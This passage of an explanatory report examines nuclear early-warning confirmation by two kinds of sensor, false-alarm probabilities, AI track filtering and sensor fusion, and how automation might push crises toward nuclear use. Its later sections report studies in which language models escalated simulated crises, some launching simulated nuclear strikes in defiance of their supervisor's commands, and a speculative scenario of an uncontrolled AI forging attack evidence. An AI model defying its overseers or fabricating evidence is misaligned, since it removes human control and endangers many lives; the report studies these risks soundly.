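where F is the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by missing an attack. Suppose a false alarm costs soldiers a few minutes in a shelter and a missed missile would be 99 times worse. The threshold is then 1 percent, and almost any plausible plume justifies a warning. If a false alarm were nine times worse than a missed attack, the threshold would be 90 percent. Nobody can put a credible number on either harm for nuclear warning, but F includes starting a nuclear war by mistake. One ambiguous signal may not reach the threshold, while a matching signal from a different kind of sensor might.

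The two standards are hard to keep apart because much of the equipment is shared. In 2011 the Army had mobile ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from the satellites and could send it straight to troops' radio networks. Today a single U.S. Space Force unit, Delta 4, operates both satellites and ground radars for strategic and battlefield warning. Its crews must also categorize each missile correctly. Strategic Command warns in the instruction that the category prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels, so a categorization error could bring a fast, loosely checked report into the system that is supposed to allow few errors.

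Hayes worries about this connection more than about any single sensor. In the 1980s, specialists were somewhat reassured by the loose links between regional commands, which they expected to dampen a local mistake before it spread. Hayes thinks the warning system is now so centralized that it could pass on and amplify a regional event within seconds or minutes. This judgment comes from reading the procedures, not from a known incident. Central crews can also catch regional errors.

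### How other states confirm an attack

The other nuclear states have published much less. The evidence about them ranges from expert reconstruction to almost nothing.

| State | Main sensors | What confirms an attack | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Infrared satellites; radars at home and abroad | Satellite and radar together | Good for the general practice; the exact rule is partly secret |
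| Russia | A few infrared satellites; radars around its borders | In Soviet times, nuclear explosions on its territory | Fair for the Soviet period, weak for today |
| China | A few infrared satellites; at least seven large radars | Unclear; possibly one verdict from combined data | Weak, mostly inferred from published research |
| Britain | American warning data; a radar in Yorkshire | Unclear | Good for the shared sensors, weak for any national rule |
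| France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Varied | Unclear | Too thin to compare |

A Soviet plan from the early 1970s called for two layers of sensors, according to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003). Satellites and over-the-horizon radars would detect American missiles soon after launch, and other radars around the country's edge would detect them later. Podvig (1994) explains that the purpose was to get a signal from detectors that used different physical principles. But the Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so it couldn't apply this rule strictly and had to depend more on the satellites.

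Geography was a further obstacle, because the Soviet Union had no radars far enough forward to detect American missiles early. Podvig argues that satellites could confirm an attack independently but couldn't give leaders more time to decide. Partly for this reason, he argues, the Soviet command system waited for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. An explosion is much stronger evidence than a missile plume or a radar echo, but a state that waits for one must accept being hit first and have forces and commanders that survive. Podvig's account draws on interviews and specialist histories, since few official documents are available.

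It is less clear what Russia would do now. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use on "receipt of reliable data" about a ballistic missile attack, which suggests an explosion is no longer required. Podvig thinks the government may have chosen this wording to keep adversaries uncertain, and that the basic procedures probably haven't changed. The doctrine doesn't define "reliable", so it doesn't establish whether one kind of sensor would be enough.

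Outside experts also disagree about the quality of Russia's new satellites, called Tundra. The older Soviet satellites looked for missile plumes against the background of space. A satellite that can look straight down can use a wider range of orbits, but it has to detect plumes against the Earth. Podvig told the journalist Shipler (2022) by email that the Tundra satellites appear to be able to look straight down, while Postol disagreed with him about the technology. RussianSpaceWeb reports that the satellites can give warning without radar, which would save about a minute, but that Russia planned to integrate them closely with its radars to reduce false alarms.

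*Early warning*, on Podvig's website, lists four Tundra satellites that may have been working in January 2026. Orbital data from late 2025 suggested that only one still worked, but all four had started drifting west at the same time, which looks more like a planned move than a series of failures. Four satellites are probably enough to watch every likely launch area continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten.

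The same page lists working radars at 11 sites, including one in Belarus. One of the listed sites is Armavir, in southern Russia, where a Ukrainian drone attack in May 2024 appears to have damaged both radars. It is unclear whether they are operating again. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) concludes that Russia does not have dual phenomenology, "at least not reliably". That still seems fair, because Russia has both kinds of sensor but perhaps not both at all times and in every direction.

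China has been building both warning satellites and large radars quickly. Defence24's *Launch on warning* cites estimates of three to five warning satellites, up from at least one in 2019. It also cites the researchers David Logan and Phillip Saunders, who count at least seven large radars at six sites. The radars have a range of about 4,000 kilometers, according to Chinese reports. With so few satellites, losing one could leave the system blind, and Chinese analysts have argued that China needs more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

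China therefore has the equipment for a two-sensor rule, but Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that it probably doesn't have the rule. They studied Chinese military and technical writing and found that researchers mostly look for technical ways to suppress false alarms. One team proposed comparing several radar scans before accepting a target, and others studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural checks that might slow a response. They also cite an analysis of 904 Chinese technical texts on AI from 2018, in which missing an attack was a greater concern than false alarms.

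Chinese researchers are also interested in sensor fusion, which can undermine a two-sensor rule even when both sensors work. If software combines heat and radar data into a single result, an operator may be unable to tell whether both sensors detected the missile or a strong signal from one outweighed a weak signal from the other. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion and a two-sensor rule can coexist. They would change their view if they found evidence that the fused result was only advisory, that each kind of sensor had a separate assessment, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more.

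Richter and Tom don't claim high confidence in their conclusion, and there are good reasons for caution. Engineers writing in technical journals tend to propose technical fixes, and a secret launch rule would be unlikely to appear there. Chinese writers have also shown concern about the danger. A 2021 article in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarized a *New York Times* investigation which found that two Chinese military institutes had published an analysis that year of false data amplified by AI. This shows growing concern, but not that China has adopted a two-sensor rule.

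Britain shares much of the American warning system. U.S. Strategic Command lists a British space operations center among those that receive its warnings, and the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire contributes to them. Britain therefore has access to evidence from both kinds of sensor, but this doesn't show what a prime minister would require before acting.

Public information about India and Pakistan is mostly about command. Saltini and colleagues note that both countries keep their command hubs close to their political centers and have less infrastructure, which raises concerns about single points of failure. This doesn't show whether either country has a two-sensor rule. Such a rule matters less to any state that plans to retaliate only after an attack has landed, because it doesn't need to decide based on a missile's plume.

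Confirmation by two kinds of sensor works best against ballistic missiles. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than a large rocket and don't follow a predictable arc, so satellites have trouble providing the first of the two detections. Those that fly low also stay below a ground radar's horizon for longer. Hayes doubts that even the modernized American system can give early warning of newer cruise missiles and drones. Russia nevertheless widened its doctrine in 2024 to cover reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", which includes weapons that are much harder to confirm with two kinds of sensor.

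## How much safer does a second sensor make a warning?

Satellites and radars rarely make the same mistake at the same time, so a warning crew can trust the two together more than either alone. How much more depends on how often their mistakes coincide, and even a small overlap removes most of the benefit.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a crew checks regularly for an attack, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that one is under way at any given check. This is the prior, the probability of an attack before the sensors report anything. Each sensor has a 95 percent chance of detecting a real attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an attack when there is none. These numbers are illustrative.

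Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = (prior × detection) / (prior × detection + (1 − prior) × false alarm)

In 100 million checks that include 1,000 attacks, one channel detects 950 of the attacks and gives about 100,000 false alarms. So about 0.9 percent of its roughly 101,000 alarms are real. The channel is rarely wrong, but nearly all its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than its errors.

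Now suppose the crew requires an alarm from a second, independent channel, meaning that a false alarm in one channel does not make a false alarm in the other more likely. The second channel detects 95 percent of the 950 attacks, or about 902, and repeats 1 in 1,000 of the false alarms, or 100. About 90 percent of the double alarms are therefore real.

The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on the prior probability of attack. If a crisis raised that prior to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean a 49 percent chance of attack instead of 0.9 percent. A prior must also refer to a period of time. Hellman, who has studied the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail, refuses to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without naming a period, such as a year. Two independent channels would give a joint false alarm about once in 2,700 years if the crew in the example checks once a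 day, but about once every two years if it checks every minute.

### When false alarms share a cause

Suppose next that 5 percent of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that sets off the other channel as well, such as a fault in a computer that handles both reports. Safety engineers call this share the beta factor, b. If p is each channel's false-alarm rate, then

joint false-alarm rate = bp + ((1 − b)p)²

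The term bp, which covers false alarms with a shared cause, is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The squared term, which covers unrelated false alarms that happen to coincide, is (0.95 × 0.001)², or about 0.9 in a million. Their sum is about 51 in a million, compared with one in a million for independent channels. There are now about 5,090 false double alarms and 902 real ones, so the chance that a double alarm is real falls from 90 percent to 15 percent.

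| Share of false alarms with a common cause (b) | Joint false alarms per million checks | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 82% |
| 1% | 11 | 45% |
| 5% | 51 | 15% |
| 10% | 101 | 8% |

A commander who considers a false alarm nine times worse than a missed attack would need to be at least 90 percent sure that an attack is real before acting on a warning. When two independent channels both report an attack, the probability that it is real just reaches that threshold. But if even 1 percent of each channel's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the other channel (a beta factor of 1 percent), the probability is only half the threshold.

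Nobody has published a beta factor for missile warning, and the formula treats the two channels as identical, so it fits missile warning imperfectly. Engineers developed the method for machines like the backup pumps in a nuclear power plant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for common-cause failures in groups of components that are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A satellite and a ground radar have little of that in common. They are more likely to share the computers, communications lines and people that handle their data, so an estimate based on the sensors alone would understate the risk of both channels failing together.

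### What the second sensor costs

If a warning requires both channels, a real attack goes unconfirmed when either one misses it. In the example, detection falls from 95 percent to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so the crew misses almost twice as many attacks. A crew that accepted an alarm from either channel would miss very few attacks but would have about twice as many false alarms as with one channel.

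| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms per million checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 95% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either of two | 99.75% | 1,999 | 0.5% |
| Both, independent | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Both, b = 5% | 90% | 51 | 15% |

Marsh (1985) argued in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* that making one of these errors less likely always makes the other more likely. That is true when commanders change only the rule or the threshold. Better evidence can reduce both errors, which is the main argument for better sensors and software.

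The other cost is time. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use "launch on warning" for a policy that accepts evidence from one kind of sensor and "launch under attack" for one that requires both. (Other writers use these terms differently.) Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the most likely time that leaders would have to decide under each policy, based on estimates from the 1980s:

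| Apparent attack | One kind of sensor | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles at the United States | 20.25 minutes | 15.25 minutes |
| Land-based missiles at Russia | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Submarine missiles at the United States | 3.25 minutes | Effectively none |
| Submarine missiles at Russia | Effectively none | Effectively none |

Waiting for the second sensor takes about five minutes when the missiles come from another continent, but it can use up all the available time when they come from a nearby submarine. Barrett and colleagues therefore assume that both countries require two kinds of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. If that is right, leaders drop the second-sensor requirement when they are most likely to believe a false alarm.

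### What the published models estimate

Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to use such reasoning to estimate the yearly risk of war. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) combined NORAD's data on false alarms with the assumption that the superpowers would launch on warning in a crisis. It concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

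Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. But the number of conferences had grown partly because the Soviet Union was testing more missiles and the Joint Chiefs had changed the criteria for calling one. The earlier model also assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if officers took too long to resolve an alarm, which left out the people who would have to order it. Marsh's own step-by-step model of the warning process suggested that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

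The 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues is more elaborate. They used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an accident down into the events that must combine to cause it. For the most familiar path to war, the calculation is roughly

yearly rate of mistaken launches = serious false alarms per year × chance that one reaches the leader × chance that the leader launches

They calculated this separately for calm periods and crises. For crises, they also counted minor alarms that crews could not resolve in time. They assumed the time to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the share still open after w minutes is e^(−w/y), where y is the average time. With an average of 3.5 minutes, the middle of their range, about 40 percent of alarms would still be open after 3.25 minutes, but only about 0.3 percent after 20.25 minutes. Submarines close to shore matter so much in the model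 because they leave less time to resolve alarms. If both countries credibly kept them far away, the median estimate of the yearly risk would fall from 0.9 percent to 0.3 percent.

That 0.9 percent is their median estimate for the yearly chance that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. The mean is 2 percent, and the 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 percent. The median falls to 0.3 percent if we assume that leaders never believe a false alarm in calm times. In the main version, about half the mean risk comes from crises, although crises take up less than 0.2 percent of the time under the assumptions about their frequency and length.

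That interval is wide because there is little evidence about the last step, the leader's decision whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues treated the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the only time a leader had faced this decision in a calm period. They began by assuming that every probability of launch was equally likely, and one case without a launch then gives an average chance of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so the average there stays at one half. Both figures depend more on the starting assumption than on evidence of how leaders behave. Even the single case is doubtful, because Podvig questions whether Yeltsin used the briefcase that day. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimated some probabilities, but they also left out many ways the system could fail.

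The model's false-alarm data include the number of threat assessment conferences held from 1977 to 1983. In the model, such a conference follows when a second sensor confirms the first, but in November 1979 and June 1980 officers held these conferences although no sensor had detected an attack. At least part of the count therefore reflects computer faults that bypassed the sensors, not agreement between satellites and radars. The model also treats its variables as uncorrelated except where one event explicitly depends on another, so it can't show what happens if a crisis and a false alarm have the same origin.

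History does little to narrow the range. After 37 years without such a war, a standard statistical test could reject a yearly risk above 8 percent but nothing lower. False alarms are also only one route to nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* distinguishes 14 scenarios. The models are better for comparing policies than for estimating the risk, and in all of them, accepting one kind of sensor instead of two makes an accidental launch more likely.

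### How two channels come to share mistakes

A second sensor cannot prevent a false alarm that arises downstream of the sensors, as in June 1980, and it can't show what a missile carries. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* gives the example of American missiles built for nuclear warheads but fitted with conventional ones. Russian satellites and radars could both correctly detect the launch of such a missile, even though it was not a nuclear attack. In the formula this looks like a shared cause of false alarms, but no improvement to the sensors would remove it.

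Shared software is becoming more common. The Space Force is building a ground system called FORGE to replace the separate systems that process warning data. According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE will process all the data centrally; it already handles satellite data, and the Space Force plans to add data from the early-warning radars. By early 2027, it is due to support the squadron that provides round-the-clock missile warning. Crews will be able to match a satellite detection with a radar track more easily, which should help them find errors in either. But a fault in the shared software could affect both the satellite and radar reports, whereas older systems kept much of the data separate.

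Training data can link the two channels' errors in a less visible way. There are no real attacks to train on, so developers of AI for either channel may have to rely on test launches and simulations. If they use the same simulation for both, and it leaves out some unusual cloud or rocket, both programs may misjudge it in the same way, even though the sensors detect different physical effects.

People can also count one piece of evidence twice. Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues cite, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. Intelligence that an enemy is preparing for war should raise the prior, but it is not evidence that missiles are in flight. In the worked example, one alarm with a crisis prior of 1 in 1,000 gives a 49 percent chance of attack. A double alarm with the same prior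 would give 95 percent, even with b at 5 percent. Blair also reported that NORAD could count an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Under such a rule, if a satellite gave a false alarm and then broke down, the outage could seem to confirm the alarm.

### Can AI reduce false alarms?

Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). That implies only about five real events a month, but Hayes reports six to 20 missiles on a single quiet shift, so the two are presumably counting different things. More sensitive satellites will add to the workload because they detect more events of every kind.

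The defense company Northrop Grumman has developed machine-learning software that sorts these tracks by comparing features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude with profiles learned from real data. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software was due to enter operational use in 2025.

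If it performs as well in service, crews would face about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. Agahi argues that this would let them concentrate on credible threats, and that AI could also recognize unusual readings from a faulty sensor. According to Tamburrini's *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI* (2023), the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence similarly thought that AI could check one sensor's detections against data from other sensors and potentially eliminate false ones.

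The trial is encouraging, but it can't establish how often the software would miss a real missile. If the trial's 100,000 tracks had the same mix as those the crews see, only about 83 were real missiles. Zero misses in 83 cases is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 3.5 percent. The developers may have included more real missiles than that, which would make the result stronger.

The effect on a double alarm depends on which false alarms the software removes. Suppose similar programs removed 80 percent of the false alarms from each channel in the worked example. If they removed alarms with shared and separate causes in equal proportion, the chance that a double alarm was real would rise from 15 to 47 percent. If they removed only alarms with separate causes, the chance would stay at 15 percent, because the 50 in a million with a shared cause would remain. Software that sorts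 infrared tracks doesn't prevent false alarms from faults later in the warning system. Similarly, Lin (2025) argues in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI could not have solved the "test tape" problem of 1979, because knowing that the data came from a test required information from outside the system.

It also matters whether the software hides doubtful tracks or labels them. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the software would flag a track as unlikely to be a missile and leave the decision to the operator. Anita McCorvey, who led the Space Force project, wanted to minimize what operators have to read. Labeling doubtful tracks preserves a human check but saves less time than hiding them. Tamburrini warns that verifying an AI system's answers may take as much time as the system was supposed to save.

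### When software merges the channels first

A newer Pentagon project would do much more than sort infrared tracks. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies to propose a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into alerts with confidence scores. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Some alerts would go to analysts, while others could feed automated command systems. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools must classify threats and identify who is behind them, even when the data are degraded.

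The project concerns space and missile threats in general, and there is no public sign that its output will be used for nuclear warning. It is a useful case because it would combine the evidence before anyone has compared the separate reports, which a two-sensor rule is meant to prevent.

Fusing the sensors' signals early, before applying a threshold to each, could catch some attacks that a strict two-sensor rule misses, because two signals that are each slightly too weak may be convincing together. But as with the fusion that Chinese researchers are studying, a single score can hide whether both sensors detected the missile. The score can also be far too high. If the software treats the channels as independent when 5 percent of their false alarms share a cause, it will show 90 percent when the correct figure is 15 percent. Developers can allow for a shared cause only if they know about it.

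Including intelligence reports in the software's score makes it easier to count the same evidence twice. The software may score a flare higher because of reports that an adversary is mobilizing, and a commander who has read the same reports may then raise the estimate again.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) applies a mathematical warning model to the attack on Pearl Harbor. The model processes information systematically but cannot determine whether that information is accurate. Its final recommendation can seem opaque, but its separate parts are much easier to understand. This is a reason to keep each channel's own report available alongside any fused score.

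Fusion may also make deliberate deception easier. An adversary who wants to fool two different kinds of sensor has to produce two different false signals that agree, which is hard. If one program interprets both, the adversary may need to mislead only that program. Tamburrini notes that researchers have caused image-recognition systems to make mistakes no person would make by altering images in ways people can hardly see. Those experiments used ordinary pictures, so they show a general weakness of the technology but don't demonstrate a way to deceive missile warning.

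### Hypersonic weapons

Maneuvering hypersonic weapons make the second detection harder to get. They travel at more than five times the speed of sound, and some ride a rocket into the upper atmosphere and then glide toward the target at a much lower altitude than a ballistic warhead.

Ground radars detect hypersonic gliders late because the gliders fly low. By the horizon formula, a glider at an altitude of 50 kilometers comes into view only about 800 kilometers away, compared with about 3,900 kilometers for a ballistic warhead near the top of its path. At an assumed speed of three kilometers per second, the glider would reach the radar about four and a half minutes after coming into view, which might leave no time for a decision.

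The radar's report would also be less informative about a glider. A ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc, so a short stretch of its path is enough to estimate where it will land. A glider can turn, and it can also return a weaker radar signal. Commanders who insisted on both kinds of sensor might not have confirmation, or a reliable idea of the target, until shortly before impact. If they acted sooner, they would be relying on infrared alone.

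The Space Force's answer is to put more satellites in low and medium orbits, closer to the weapon. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who works on FORGE, told Sodders that crews would no longer see a launch that "disappears and reappears". The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in February 2026 for inexpensive sensors that could track hypersonic and ballistic missiles and tell real threats from decoys. The unit hopes to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

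Continuous tracking would give commanders a better idea of where a glider was going. But if the additional satellites also detect heat, their agreement with the existing satellites is not dual phenomenology. The two sets of satellites could share software, training data and some sources of error, so their beta factor would probably be higher than that of a satellite and a radar.

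## How could automation push a crisis toward nuclear use?

Even if every satellite and radar works correctly, a crisis can move toward nuclear use because of how each side responds to what it sees. Automation could contribute in four ways. A machine could escalate the crisis on its own. People could act on a machine's assessment because they have no time, or no grounds, to reject it. Two opponents' automated systems could escalate in response to each other. And AI in a conventional war could make one side fear for its nuclear missiles or warning system.

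### A machine acts on its own

Software could launch a nuclear weapon only if somebody connected it to the launch system and removed the people who now write, check and carry out the order. A false reading or a badly written rule could then be enough to cause a launch. RAND, a research organization, concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause nuclear use because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). RAND said this could change if states built AI models into the chain of decisions or if a model gained unauthorized access to command systems.

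Peter Singer, who writes about war and technology (not the philosopher), thinks states have little reason to build a machine that could order a nuclear launch. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that political leaders trust their own judgment too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up that control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

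Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They need it to find moving targets among thousands of other objects, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project. The argument from leaders' self-interest is more convincing, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automating a nuclear threat could make it more effective, which would give leaders a motive to hand over control or pretend to.

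Autonomous weapons with conventional arms could also start a conflict that turns nuclear. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* includes a scenario in which an incident involving such weapons escalates to nuclear war. Suppose a drone boat misidentifies a patrol ship and sinks it. The other side can't tell whether the attack was deliberate, so it retaliates. People make the decisions from then on, but in a crisis that neither side intended to start.

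Strategists call a nuclear war "catalytic" when a third party deliberately provokes it, usually a smaller state or an ally with something to gain. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) suggests that an AI system outside anyone's control could be the third party. Such a system might not need launch codes if it could forge convincing evidence of an attack. Panda offers the idea as speculation and says he has not seen it elsewhere, and no actual case yet supports it.

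### People cannot reject what a machine tells them

An officer who doubts an assessment needs time to check it and evidence to check it against, and AI can leave the officer with less of both. AI produces assessments faster, so people are expected to act on them sooner. Like sensor fusion, it can also hide which source supports which claim. A person still makes the decision, but has little basis for departing from the assessment.

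In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN investigation by Lillis and Cohen (2026). An intelligence report had described the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military planned to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials reexamined the report and found the error.

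Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian summary of the CNN investigation, notes that military officials trust documents in this format. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made the chatbot's error look like checked intelligence.

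The account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. A defense official told the outlet that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports but is committed to rigorous verification. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war". That may be too strong, because boarding a ship is several steps short of war and nobody reported a change in the readiness of nuclear forces. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice this real one.

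Officials caught this error by taking a second look at the evidence, which they had time to do because a ship moves slowly. A missile warning crew might have only minutes. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and several said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough.

Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A model trained on an opponent's routine peacetime activity may classify a defensive alert as preparation for an attack because its training data include few such alerts. Officers would then trust the model too much because of its past accuracy, just when its assessments had become less reliable.

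### What models recommend when researchers ask them

If leaders or their staff consult AI about what to do, the risk also depends on what the AI recommends. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes an influential 2024 test in which Rivera and colleagues had five large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of nations while another model simulated the consequences of their actions. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now obsolete, but Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 from 12 newer ones, and those with stronger reasoning were not safer. Some of the 12 launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands.

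*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), the largest study so far, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote the scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear state in a crisis or conflict must decide how far to escalate. The others concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

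In each escalation scenario, the model advises a named state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the state and sometimes added sentences to increase the pressure. They gave each model each version five times, with the options in random order. Across all the topics, this produced 380,560 responses.

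Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its escalation responses, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The two nuclear options, threat and use, together made up between 8 percent of responses (for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu) and 23 percent (for GLM, another Chinese model). Every model chose them less often than chance, since picking at random among the five options would have given a nuclear one 40 percent of the time. Jensen and colleagues did not collect answers from human experts, so we can't tell whether 23 percent is high for an adviser.

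The models also often contradicted themselves when the researchers repeated a question:

| Model | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts on which some runs were nuclear and others were not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

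Requiring five identical answers is a strict test. If a model had an 84.5 percent chance of giving its usual answer each time, all five would match only about 43 percent of the time (0.845⁵). The last column is more worrying for anyone who might use such a model as an adviser, because on about a quarter of the prompts, one staff officer could have received a nuclear recommendation and another, asking the same question, a non-nuclear one. Consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its responses.

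On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. The models often reasoned from each state's declared policies, so these differences aren't necessarily bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Pressure had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on the opponent's homeland. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five. Language may also matter, and the benchmark used only English prompts. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear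 strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

A fixed menu of answers can push models toward answers they would not otherwise give. When the researchers repeated a sample of the escalation questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 12 of 64 responses. Across all topics, they proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. Most combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Two experts separately judged which listed option each alternative most resembled. For 28 of the 40, at least one expert picked the model's usual answer, so the menu probably simplified the models' advice more than it distorted it.

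### Two automated systems react to each other

The benchmark asks for one recommendation and stops. In a real crisis the opponent responds, and the opponent's response may also come from a machine. Suppose each side answers every step with one that is r times as large. (This is a simplification, since nobody can measure escalation so precisely.) After n responses, the original step has grown by a factor of

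rⁿ

If r is 0.8, the crisis fades, and after seven responses the steps are a fifth as large as the first. If r is 1.1, they nearly double over the same seven responses. Automation could raise r if each side's software classifies the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. Automation also shortens the time between steps. Seven responses take seven hours if staff need an hour for each one, but seven minutes if software takes a minute. Leaders could notice the pattern and call each other within seven hours, but might not within seven minutes.

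Singer adds that neither side could rehearse such an encounter, because states keep their best military AI secret. Two such systems will probably first interact in a real confrontation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises in which two language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intended action and chose its actual one without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model that the step was unintended.

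The table gives the percentage of times that each model reached each level:

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

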